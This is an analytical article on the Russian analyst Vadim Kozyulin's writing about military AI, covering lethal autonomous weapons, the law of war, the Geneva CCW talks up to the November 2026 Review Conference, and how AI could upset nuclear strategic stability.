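# Vadim Kozyulin on military AI, autonomous weapons and strategic stability

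## Kozyulin's career and the three threats from military AI

Vadim Kozyulin is a Russian security analyst who writes on arms control, the arms trade and the military uses of artificial intelligence. He worked for 27 years at the PIR Center, a non-governmental research institute in Moscow, and is now chief researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Since 2018 he has sorted the dangers of military AI into three groups: people may lose control over individual weapons, new weapons may upset the nuclear balance, and armed forces may hand the work of command to machines because people are too slow for it.

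### Career and institutions

Kozyulin graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, and worked in the ministry as the Soviet Union dissolved. He also worked for the newspaper *Moscow News*. According to PIR Center's staff profile *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he was on the center's staff from 1994 to 2021 and has been a consultant to it since. He belongs to an expert council on the law of war at the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, and takes part in the Dartmouth dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between Americans and Russians that began in 1960. He also took part in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers active from 2017 to 2022. A second PIR Center profile, *Vadim Kozyulin*, also lists a professorship at Russia's Academy of Military Science and participation in a roundtable on AI and security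 run by the UN's disarmament research institute.

Kozyulin worked in the arms trade before he wrote about AI. According to the author's note in his short PIR Center paper *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* (2019) ("Artificial intelligence in the military sphere"), he was the Russian representative of Kazspetsexport, a Kazakh state arms trader, and worked closely with arms exporters in the former Soviet states and beyond. His dissertation was on arms cooperation and stability in Central Asia. This background shows in his writing on AI, which covers programmes, budgets and hardware in detail but how the algorithms work only briefly.

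Of his two institutions, only the Diplomatic Academy is a government body. The PIR Center, founded in 1994, published the journal *Security Index* until 2016. It does work with government institutions, and held its April seminar on military AI jointly with MGIMO (PIR Center, 2026). The Diplomatic Academy trains diplomats and does research within the Foreign Ministry's system. The title slide of *Военный искусственный интеллект* (2026) ("Military artificial intelligence"), the lecture Kozyulin gave at that seminar on 2 April, now places the Academy under MGIMO, which belongs to the same ministry. The ministry also represents Russia in the international talks on autonomous weapons, so Kozyulin's present employer is a party to one of the disputes he analyses.

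Kozyulin's research at the Academy is partly advice to the government. In July 2024 the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry published a report on AI and geopolitics by Evgeny Pashentsev and Kozyulin, who suggest that Russia gather a coalition of states which share its views on keeping data within national borders. But he does not simply repeat the government's position. In a discussion paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that security interests and rivalry gave the Russian military a reason to postpone moral questions about autonomous weapons, and that this could make an arms race worse. He has remained frank about Russian weaknesses since moving to the Academy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Power Potential*, Kozyulin and Sidorova (2025) list sanctions, growing dependence on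 Chinese equipment and a brain drain that sped up after 23 February 2022. He seems well placed to describe Russian thinking, but less detached about American intentions.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States dispute the exact definition. In a 2018 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Kozyulin described them as weapons able to hit targets "without human participation". Taken literally, that definition would cover almost no weapons, because a person always activates them.

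Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are hard to define because older weapons already have some of the same capabilities. A broad definition would include weapons that armies have used for decades, but narrowing it may leave out the systems people worry about. On a 2026 slide, Kozyulin listed the S-400 air defence system, the Kalibr cruise missile and the 53-65 torpedo under definitional difficulties. He then listed some "precursors" of LAWS, including the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike), and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun.

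States discuss LAWS in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons on humanitarian grounds. In December 2016 its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about emerging technologies in this area. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the group's documents are advisory.

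The law at issue is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its main duties for this purpose stand in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions:

- Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants.
- They must not attack where the expected civilian harm would be excessive next to the military advantage.
- They must take feasible precautions to spare civilians.
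- They may not use weapons that cause superfluous injury.

Article 36 of the protocol also obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break the law. The Martens Clause of 1899, named after the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens, underlies these rules. Where no written rule applies, it holds the parties to the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

On his 2026 slide about these rules, Kozyulin describes proportionality more loosely, as a match between the means of war and the expected military advantage. This leaves out probable civilian harm, which the legal test weighs against the military gain. The omission matters because one of the main points in dispute is whether a machine could make that judgement.

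In the legal debate over these weapons, "meaningful human control" is a disputed standard for how much say a person must keep over a weapon's use of force. Kozyulin reported in 2018 that commentators believed the governments at the 2016 conference agreed on the need for such control, despite their differences over terms. He did not say that he shared this belief.

### Strategic stability

Kozyulin's argument about nuclear forces starts from a joint statement that the Soviet Union and the United States made at their Washington summit in June 1990. The statement described strategic stability as a state of relations in which neither power has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. According to Kozyulin, the two governments distinguished crisis stability, in which neither side has serious opportunities or incentives for a first strike even in a crisis, from arms race stability, in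 which neither has an incentive to build up its strategic forces sharply.

An arms race can start even when neither side has a reason to strike first. If two powers each hide enough missiles at sea to retaliate after any attack, neither gains by shooting first, so a crisis stays manageable. But if one of them then builds missile defences, the other may want hundreds more missiles to get through, and an arms race begins.

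His wording varies. In his paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, he defined strategic stability as a whole in the language of crisis stability. He also remarked that the 1990 formula leaves out all but two nuclear powers. Saalman (2019) gives a wider definition in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to which Kozyulin contributed a chapter. Under that definition, stability exists when countries are confident that no adversary can undermine their nuclear deterrent, whether by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. A conventional drone that finds missile submarines is clearly a threat under the SIPRI definition, but calling it one under the 1990 formula requires showing that it would tempt a government to strike first or build more weapons.

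### The three groups of threats

The same division appears in four texts over eight years. Two of them use the term C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or roughly everything a headquarters uses to learn what is happening and give orders. C3ISR is the same without the computers.

| Text | Weapons | Nuclear balance | Command |
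|---|---|---|---|
| Kozyulin, 2018 article | The "meaningful human control problem" | "Breaches of strategic stability" | Drastically less time for strategic decisions |
| Chapter in Saalman, October 2019 | LAWS that pick targets by unknown algorithms, without human supervision | Military dominance, or even a disarming first strike | "C4ISR outsourcing" or "strategic time pressure" |
| Kozyulin, 2019 PIR Center paper | Meaningful human control | Longer reach for armed forces, and oceans in which submarines are easier to find | C3ISR outsourcing |
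| Kozyulin, April 2026 lecture | Meaningful human control | Strategic stability, with signs of a new arms race | C4ISR outsourcing and strategic time pressure |

Kozyulin mostly reports other people's fears about autonomous weapons. In the 2018 article he names campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. They thought it highly probable that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with IHL and that nobody would answer for unlawful killings. Critics added that a machine lacks the sympathy that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. Kozyulin then called it a mistake to think that LAWS had exposed gaps in the law that needed filling at once. By 2026 he was telling his audience that LAWS can comply with IHL. The first heading in his scheme therefore describes a public controversy at least as much as a danger he believes in.

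He gives more of his own views on the nuclear balance. The 2018 list of risks under this heading covers one country gaining global military superiority, a new arms race, more international tension, less openness about military programmes, disregard for international law, and the spread of dangerous technology to non-state groups. The heading takes in any effect new weapons might have on relations between states, and only some of these risks concern strategic stability in the 1990 sense. The spread of technology to non-state groups, for example, is serious, but it gives neither Washington nor Moscow an obvious reason to launch first.

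Kozyulin's argument about command is the most distinctive of the three. He called the threat "strategic time pressure" (*strategichesky tseitnot*), using the chess term for running short of time on the clock. In his account, computers take over sifting intelligence because there is too much of it. As events speed up and the time to judge them shrinks, the machines also begin to draft the options. Eventually, Kozyulin wrote, people "will have just one button to press" to approve what the machine has decided. He saw the resulting risks as too little time for meaningful decisions, too little human control, strategic choices made by algorithm, and a lack of understanding between person and machine.

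Kozyulin's three categories are useful, but they overlap. The weapons and command categories both raise the problem of human control, over the firing of weapons and over decisions at headquarters, and he lists "insufficient human control" among the risks in command. The nuclear category differs because it does not depend on anyone losing control. A fleet of drones that hunted submarines under close human direction would alarm a nuclear power just as much as an autonomous fleet. Even a perfect ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave most of his nuclear and command concerns unresolved.

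Kozyulin seems to have adjusted the scheme with this in mind. In 2018 he presented all three groups as threats from "AI-based LAWS", a term that fits the nuclear and command material badly. He calls them threats from AI in his chapter in Saalman, and threats from military AI in the 2026 slides.

In the 2019 PIR Center paper, Kozyulin remarked that human control over weapons was the only one of the three problems the public had noticed, and that states were discussing it under the CCW. This seems right about public debate and treaty diplomacy at the time, but less so about specialists. SIPRI and a Chinese institute had held a workshop on AI and nuclear risk in Beijing in September 2018, and his own chapter came out of that project. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, participants at a UN workshop in August 2019 observed that LAWS get popular attention because people can easily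 imagine them, and went on to discuss the speed of decisions and the corruption of command systems. The remark is also out of date, since by 2026 Kozyulin could list a series of intergovernmental summits on military AI in general, starting in The Hague in 2023.

### The main texts and how far to trust them

The fullest signed statements of the scheme are the 2018 article and the SIPRI chapter, "Regulatory frameworks for military artificial intelligence". The chapter reuses whole passages of the article and adds footnotes, a discussion of possible rules, and a note that the views are the author's own. The 2019 PIR Center paper is shorter, has no footnotes and is more of an essay. It introduces "technological dictate", his term for new technologies compelling states to adopt them for war. The scheme's four appearances show that he has held to it, but they are not four separate pieces of evidence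 for it.

The UN discussion paper, dated July 2019 and labelled "A Russian Perspective", is the best documented of the early texts. In it, Kozyulin has sections on strategic stability and on outsourcing command to AI, but he does not set out the three groups. He gives human control over weapons only a few lines, mainly to note that Russian civil society paid it little attention. In a 2025 article in a peer-reviewed Russian journal, Kozyulin and Lidiya Sidorova take a different approach. They build an index of military power and assume that AI now matters about as much in it as nuclear weapons do.

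Authorship is less certain in the 2024 Academy report. The imprint lists Pashentsev and Kozyulin for the whole report, and none of the ten chapters is signed. Chapter 3, on AI and military power, is very probably Kozyulin's work. It cites two of his older articles, and several of its passages reappear almost word for word in Kozyulin and Sidorova, including one on a Pentagon claim that AI and satellite links can cut the time needed to destroy a target from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

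Slides and seminar reports are thinner evidence than any of these. A slide gives a claim without the reasoning, and often without a source. It can also be unclear whose claim it is. A Human Rights Watch warning that autonomous weapons will violate IHL appears twice in the 2026 deck, shortly before slides with the opposite argument. The PIR Center's summary of the same lecture is also open to doubt. In several places it uses "SALW", the usual abbreviation for small arms and light weapons, where the subject is plainly autonomous weapons. It also differs from the slides in substance. On his slide, Kozyulin called the CCW the optimal forum for discussing LAWS, but according to the summary, he hoped it could become one in the future. He may well have written the first and said the second aloud.

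## Autonomous weapons: the case against a ban and the Geneva talks

Kozyulin's two main claims about lethal autonomous weapons are that states cannot ban them and that machines could follow international humanitarian law better than soldiers do. He came to both positions gradually. They are now close to those of the Russian government, which kept states in Geneva from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026.

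### How his position developed

In 2016 Kozyulin moderated a PIR Center round table on combat robots for the journal *Security Index*. According to PIR Center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017), Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to start discussing a pre-emptive ban, and said they could do so by settling how much human control each decision to kill requires. Andrey Grebenshchikov of the Russian Foreign Ministry held that international humanitarian law already restricts such weapons if armies strictly observe it. Albert Efimov, who ran a robotics centre at the Skolkovo Foundation, thought the alarm somewhat premature because AI at the time could not choose its own targets. Kozyulin gives no opinion of his own in PIR Center's summary.

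In his 2019 chapter in Saalman, he listed several options for regulation. He suggested that a political declaration might be the easiest to achieve, because states could add verification and binding duties later. They could also sign a formal but non-binding agreement, or write a code of conduct listing what is and is not allowed. He pointed to national rules that others might copy, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Another model was the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts worked out how existing law applies to cyber operations. He also proposed bringing combat drones under European arms control treaties. A pre-emptive ban came last, because it would need complex organisational and technical solutions that seemed "distant possibilities at the moment".

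He was firmer at a seminar in March 2022. PIR Center's *International Humanitarian Law And International Regulation Of The Laws Were Discussed* (2022) reports that he argued that prohibiting or restricting the development of LAWS was not feasible, and that LAWS could comply with IHL as well as people, perhaps better. He also said that the real reason to consider limits was human dignity. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists a talk he gave three months earlier, at a Red Cross round table in Moscow, on whether such weapons threaten human dignity.

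In his April 2026 slides, Kozyulin draws seven conclusions about LAWS. He now calls a ban impossible "for a number of reasons", dropping his earlier qualifier "at the moment". This is mostly a change of emphasis, since he never favoured a ban and had denied in 2018 that the law had urgent gaps. He seems to have changed his position on human dignity, which he no longer offers as a reason for limits. His sixth conclusion is that ethics, human rights and human dignity are "taken into account, but not discussed", though he may only be describing how diplomats behave in Geneva.

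### Why he thinks a ban is impossible

Kozyulin lists four obstacles on his slide: a lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio links and electronic warfare. He does not explain them there, but the reasoning is fairly easy to infer.

Trust and verification matter because autonomy is largely a matter of software. An inspector can examine a drone's hardware, but its code determines whether a person or a program picks the target, and the owner can change that code after the inspection. A government that distrusts its rivals will assume that they cheat, and will want the same weapons itself. Kozyulin was more hopeful about verification in 2019, when he wrote in Saalman that blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, could give states "reliable technical control" over the use of robots in exercises and in combat. He also thought that satellites and social networks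 could give early warning of new threats. He does not say in the slides why he gave up on these ideas.

Armies want autonomy because electronic warfare can disrupt the radio links that drones depend on. An ordinary drone sends video to its operator and receives commands back. A jammer drowns out that signal, and often satellite navigation too, leaving the drone unable to receive commands or determine its position. A drone that can recognise terrain and targets by itself can still finish the attack. Limited bandwidth also makes autonomy useful. Kozyulin notes that armies are moving from several operators per drone to one operator for several drones, and one person cannot closely watch a dozen video feeds.

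Russia's own drone programme is good evidence for this. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that jamming and heavy losses are pushing Russia beyond remote control. Her main example is the V2U, an attack drone. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to run AI software on board. In combat the drones flew through jamming, selected targets and seemed to coordinate in groups using painted markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that Russia kept developing and using the drone despite civilian casualties.

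She also shows how hard it would be to control the supply of components. Of 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from US-based companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. They reached Russia despite sanctions.

But this doesn't make a ban impossible. Autonomy is not the only answer to jamming, since both armies in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. The V2U also gives some hope for verification, because its missing radio parts revealed that it was autonomous. States have already banned one new weapon before it spread. They used the CCW to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, as Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. Autonomy is much more useful to armies than blinding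 lasers were, and much easier to hide, so Kozyulin is probably right that many states would resist a ban and some would cheat, but "impossible" overstates these difficulties.

Most governments that want new rules are not asking for a total ban. Creutz describes growing support for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. A drone that loses its signal and then hits a radar station might remain legal under such a treaty, perhaps with limits on where and for how long it may search for targets. Kozyulin's four obstacles would still make cheating easier, but they do not show that the rules would be pointless.

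### Can machines obey the law better than people?

Kozyulin bases his second claim partly on a table in which he turns each principle of IHL into a technical task. A shortened version follows.

| Principle | What the machine must do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Recognise the object | Knowledge of how military and civilian objects differ, an image library, pattern recognition |
| Proportionality | Assess the military advantage, choose the means, balance the two | The ability to assess military advantage, calculation of means, computing power |
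| Precautions in attack | Recognise patterns, assess the risk to civilians, rule out strikes on them | Knowledge of how military and civilian objects differ and of civilians' needs, computing power |
| No superfluous injury | Find the least force necessary, rule out strikes on civilians | Computing power |

The row on distinction is the most convincing. Software can learn to tell a tank from a bus, but people are harder to classify. A soldier who is surrendering looks much like one who is not, and a civilian who picks up a rifle may become a lawful target for as long as he fights. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and intend to do, which an image library only partly captures.

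In the row on proportionality, Kozyulin mostly restates the problem. He lists "the ability to assess military advantage" among the things the machine needs, but whether a machine can do this is the point in dispute. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on the commander's plan for the next week. Civilian deaths and military gain also have no common unit, so more computing power does not settle how to weigh them. The last row also contains a mistake, because the rule against superfluous injury mainly protects soldiers, and ruling out strikes on civilians does not satisfy it.

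Yulia Tseshkovskaya, who works for the driverless vehicle company Evocargo, was a commentator at Kozyulin's lecture. According to the PIR Center, she warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and added that human values are extremely difficult to put into a form that a machine can use.

Kozyulin's argument is stronger if the machine does not make all these judgements. A commander could weigh the expected harm beforehand and send the weapon only to an area of sea or desert with few civilians. The machine would then only have to recognise a warship or a tank, and it would do so without fear, anger or exhaustion. Kozyulin cites American and Russian papers from the Geneva talks that make similar points. The Americans argued in 2018 that new technology could reduce civilian casualties and make incidents easier to investigate. The Russians argued in 2019 that LAWS could reduce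 harm arising from an operator's mental state and from his moral and religious attitudes. The inclusion of moral attitudes is odd, since critics of LAWS see an operator's morality as a safeguard.

#### The Nagorno-Karabakh example

Kozyulin uses the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh as evidence. On one slide he lists weapons that groups including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch confirmed had struck civilian sites, among them heavy artillery, Grad and Smerch rockets, cluster munitions, aerial bombs and Scud ballistic missiles. Next to the list he quotes Peter Maurer, then president of the Red Cross, who said that his organisation had not seen a war without violations in 157 years. The next slide lists the drones used in the war, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Israeli Harop, which he calls "prototypes" of LAWS. He means the reader to notice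 that the first list contains no drones.

The comparison doesn't support the conclusion. Kozyulin gives no figures for strikes or civilian deaths by weapon type, so readers can't calculate deaths per strike. Armies also fired rockets and Scuds into towns, while they mostly used drones against tanks and air defences, so the drones would seldom have hit towns anyway. A fair test would compare civilian harm per strike when autonomous and human-guided weapons are used against similar targets under the same orders.

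Besides, human operators flew most of these drones, including the TB2 and the larger Israeli models, by remote control. The Harop can home in on a radar by itself, but an operator can also steer it. So the war may show that guided weapons hit fewer civilians than unguided rockets, which is plausible but has little to do with autonomy. Russia's own definition of LAWS weakens the example further. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Russia defined them as fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any involvement of an operator. That excludes the piloted drones and probably the exploding ones.

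#### The claim about twentieth-century weapons

Kozyulin went further in his 2022 statement. The PIR Center quotes him as saying that LAWS had made compliance more reliable in practice, and that "all recorded violations of IHL in recent decades" had involved 20th-century weapons. But there was hardly any practical experience to support the first claim. Four years later, Creutz wrote that it was still unclear whether fully autonomous weapons had ever killed anyone in battle.

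The second half of the claim is now out of date. In 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had repeatedly used small drones to attack civilians in the Kherson region, and it classed the attacks as war crimes. These were modern weapons, but people steered them by live video and could see whom they were about to hit, so the finding is weak evidence about autonomy. If anything, it supports Kozyulin's view that human control does not guarantee lawful behaviour. The V2U is stronger evidence against him, because it probably has no operator, and Bondar links it to civilian casualties. But she does not compare it with piloted drones, so it cannot settle the question either, and nobody seems to have the data needed to test his claim.

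### The case for a treaty and the question of responsibility

Human Rights Watch, whose warnings Kozyulin quotes in his slides, has set out the opposing case at length. In Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the group argues that autonomous weapons threaten six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It wants a treaty with three main parts:

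- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on systems that work without such control and on systems that target people;
- rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

The treaty would cover policing as well as war. Talks under the CCW concern armed conflict, so they largely leave out the police use that the group expects. Kozyulin similarly warns elsewhere in his slides that aggressive military applications may spill over into civilian life.

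Some of these arguments depend on what machines can do. Human Rights Watch thinks a machine is unlikely ever to read human behaviour as well as a person does, which is a risky prediction given how fast AI is improving. The group also argues from dignity that a machine is not alive and cannot understand the value of a life, so it treats its target as a set of data points, however accurately it shoots. If so, better engineering cannot answer this objection, though it could in time answer most of the others, and Kozyulin was right in 2022 to call dignity the real reason for limits.

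The right to a remedy raises the problem of responsibility. When a weapon acts in a way its operator could not foresee, a court will struggle to convict the operator, and victims will struggle to win a civil case against the programmers. Human Rights Watch calls this an accountability gap. At the April 2026 lecture, Kozyulin answered that AI is only a tool with people behind it, such as a communications operator or an IT specialist. The PIR Center quotes him as saying that "responsibility for killing people using these systems lies solely with humans".

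His critics would agree that a machine cannot be guilty, but they ask which person is, and on what charge. Suppose an officer follows every procedure and sends out a drone that passed all its tests, and the drone attacks a school bus it has mistaken for an army truck. The officer did not intend the deaths and had no reason to expect them, and the programmer may have written reasonable code years earlier. Even if everyone accepts that humans are responsible, there may be nobody to convict. The Russian Federation is more specific than Kozyulin. It places responsibility on the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use, and requires that official to understand how the weapon works. That would help in cases of recklessness, but not in this example, where the officer followed every procedure.

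### How close he is to the Russian government

Kozyulin's seven conclusions can be compared with the papers Russia sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, on LAWS, and in 2025, on military AI in general.

| Kozyulin, April 2026 | Russia's submissions, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. States cannot ban LAWS or stop their development | There are no convincing reasons for bans or restrictions |
| 2. LAWS can comply with IHL and open new ways of doing so | LAWS can outperform operators and reduce errors, and IHL fully applies to them |
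| 3. People stay responsible at every stage of a weapon's life | States and individuals, including developers, are responsible at all times |
| 4. People keep control, perhaps indirectly, in forms each state chooses, and operators can stop a mission | States choose the forms of control, which need not be direct, and operators can end a mission |
| 5. The CCW is the optimal forum | The CCW is the best suited forum, and its expert group the optimal one |
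| 6. Ethics, human rights and dignity are taken into account but not discussed | Humanity, public conscience and human rights are not sufficient grounds for a ban by themselves |
| 7. States must decide whether current law is enough, and whether they need binding rules | Current law is enough |

Kozyulin's views overlap heavily with Russia's position, and in the fourth and fifth rows even the wording overlaps. But Russia sees no need for a ban, while Kozyulin says that a ban could not work, which doesn't rule out his thinking that one might have been desirable. He also treats the need for binding rules as an open question. He uses "meaningful human control" as the heading for this whole part of his lecture, whereas Russia told the UN in 2025 that the phrase has no general relation to law and only politicises the debate. Russia also called the international summits on responsible military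 AI "destructive", while Kozyulin describes them neutrally. The code of conduct he suggested in 2019 resembles the "rules of behaviour" that Russia considers premature.

The fourth conclusion is a problem for both Kozyulin and the government, because both want an operator to be able to call off an attack in an emergency. But Kozyulin also argues that jamming will often cut the operator off from the weapon, and if Bondar's sources are right, the V2U has no link through which anyone could call it off. An army can limit such a drone's range and flight time before launch, and Russia counts such limits as control, but it can't promise to stop by radio a weapon it builds to work without a link.

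The obvious explanation for Russia's position is military interest, since a state that builds such weapons has little reason to restrict them. Creutz, drawing on work by the researcher Anna Nadibaidze, gives more weight to Russia's idea of itself as a great power. On this account, Moscow mainly wants an equal say in the debate and a world with several centres of power. This would help to explain why Russia doesn't welcome limits on the United States and China, even though it lags behind them in AI. It also fits the submissions, in which Russia objects to sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the preferences of one group of states, and insists on a forum where it can block a decision. Pride and military interest would both lead Russia to this position, so the documents can't show which matters more.

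### The UN votes and the 2026 Review Conference

Russia has voted against autonomous weapons resolutions in the General Assembly, where it has no veto. Kozyulin records that in November 2023 a draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems won 164 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, with only Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger against.

His slide on the following year's votes is unreliable. It describes resolution 79/239 as a resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted on 2 December 2024, with the United States and Russia against and China abstaining, and that called for treaty talks to finish by the end of 2026. Russia's reply to the resolution, however, dates it to 24 December. Kozyulin seems to have confused it with resolution 79/62, on LAWS, which the Assembly adopted earlier that month. According to Creutz, 166 states voted for 79/62, Russia, Belarus and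 North Korea voted against, and China abstained. This matches the slide on China's abstention but not on the American vote. The 2026 deadline resembles one that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in 2023.

In Geneva, by contrast, Russia can block a text on its own. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met there in November 2026, as the expert group's mandate was running out. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

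The proposal failed within the week. Løvold (2026), who followed the drafting from Geneva and plainly favours a treaty, describes the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By his account, the supporters gave way step by step to bring in Moscow and Washington. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last night, a new version left open whether the instrument would be binding at all. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

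Other accounts agree on the result. Ziegler, a law professor in Lausanne, reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will keep drafting the document until 2028 and recommend whether it should have legal force.

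Kozyulin was right when he told his audience in April that the international discussion was stagnating. In Løvold's account, the consensus rule and the objections of Russia and the United States stopped the negotiations. The technical obstacles on Kozyulin's slide, such as jamming and verification, do not seem to have been decisive.

Supporters of a treaty can now pursue it in another forum. Human Rights Watch had already called for one that decides by vote, though a treaty made there might not include the states that build most of these weapons. Creutz expects non-binding rules to make more progress with the great powers. Kozyulin suggested roughly the same in 2019, when he ranked a political declaration as the easiest option. Russia might still stay out, since Creutz says it opposes non-binding rules on these weapons too.

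## How AI could upset the nuclear balance

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to hit back after a first strike. This second-strike capability depends on weapons that the enemy can't find, reach or block. In his 2019 chapter in Saalman, Kozyulin argued that military AI undermines stability if it makes a first strike more effective and helps the attacker avoid retaliation. His texts suggest four main ways this could happen: drones could follow missile submarines, swarms could get past air defences, missile defences and cyberattacks could stop missiles, and hypersonic and space weapons could do jobs that once needed nuclear warheads.

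The evidence that these technologies encourage an arms race is fairly good, but the evidence that they could soon disarm a large nuclear power, which would threaten crisis stability, is much weaker. Kozyulin's emphasis also seems to have shifted toward arms races. In 2019 he wrote about a disarming first strike, but the conclusions of his 2026 slides mention only arms race stability.

### Following missile submarines

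Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because they are hidden. In his 2019 PIR Center paper, Kozyulin predicted that autonomous weapons would eventually be able to detect and pursue them. A drone might wait near a port or strait, pick up a submarine as it leaves, follow it for weeks and report its position. If war looked likely, the drone's owner could sink the submarine before it fired. A government that knew its submarines were vulnerable in this way might fire first, which makes such drones a threat to crisis stability.

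The main example in the 2026 slides is Sea Hunter, an unmanned American surface ship. According to Kozyulin, it costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship and a fortieth as much to run, and it can stay at sea for 90 days. He also lists two underwater drones, Boeing's 50-tonne Orca and the much smaller Israeli BlueWhale.

Kozyulin's own figures show why unmanned vessels would have difficulty tracking nuclear submarines. BlueWhale does 7 knots under water, so a nuclear submarine can outrun it. Orca has to surface and run its diesel generators when its batteries are low, which reveals its position. Sea Hunter is fast enough at 27 knots, but the opposing navy can see it, jam it or block its path.

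Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that underwater drones would struggle to track submarines in real time. They have little room for power and equipment, and communication under water is hard. Even watching the known chokepoints, he says, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

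He adds that the risk would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI already has. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average researcher thought AI would need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, but AI systems were doing it by 2026. Better software can't make radio waves travel far through seawater, though, and batteries have improved much more slowly than AI.

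### Getting past air defences

An air defence battery has a limited number of missiles. A swarm of cheap drones can use them up or destroy the battery's radar, letting bombers and cruise missiles through. Kozyulin's examples include the American Gremlins, reusable drones that a bomber would launch in groups to jam or attack air and missile defences. The drones need AI to coordinate with each other and find targets without constant instructions.

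The effect on crisis stability depends on what the defences protect. Losing a supply depot has no nuclear consequences, but the same drones could hit nuclear bombers or the radars that warn of a missile attack. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a review of the Russian debate, reports that some Russian specialists were already worried about this risk.

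Kozyulin doesn't mention the Ukrainian strikes in his slides, although they support his argument better than the American prototypes do. They also show the argument's limits, since Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that its missiles and submarines could still retaliate.

Cheap drones threaten arms race stability. Kozyulin puts the price of the American Valkyrie, a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters, at $2–3 million. A state can afford many of them at that price, and its rivals then need more defences and drones of their own.

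### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence is most destabilising when combined with a first strike. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and its enemy can intercept 30. If the country fires all 300, the defence makes little difference. But if a surprise attack destroys 270 of them on the ground, the same defence might stop the remaining 30. The weaker side therefore has a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more missiles in peacetime, which threatens both kinds of stability.

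Kozyulin's 2019 chapter also covers "left-of-launch" attacks, which use cyberweapons or electronic interference to disable a missile before it flies. The name refers to a timeline, with events before the launch on the left. He says little about what AI would do in such an attack, though it could presumably help find flaws in the missile's control system. These weapons are especially troubling because the attacker has to keep its method secret, or the victim will fix the flaw. No government can therefore be sure that its missiles would work. A government might build extra missiles to be safe.

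A cyberattack could also cause a crisis by mistake. SIPRI gives the example of an attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The attacker may only want to disrupt a conventional war, but the victim may think its nuclear deterrent is under attack.

Missile defence has clearly encouraged an arms race, though AI had little to do with it. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) writes that America's unlimited missile defence programme prompted Russia to develop new nuclear delivery systems, which the United States then used to justify developing its own arsenal. Stefanovich works at a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and an American analyst might order these events differently.

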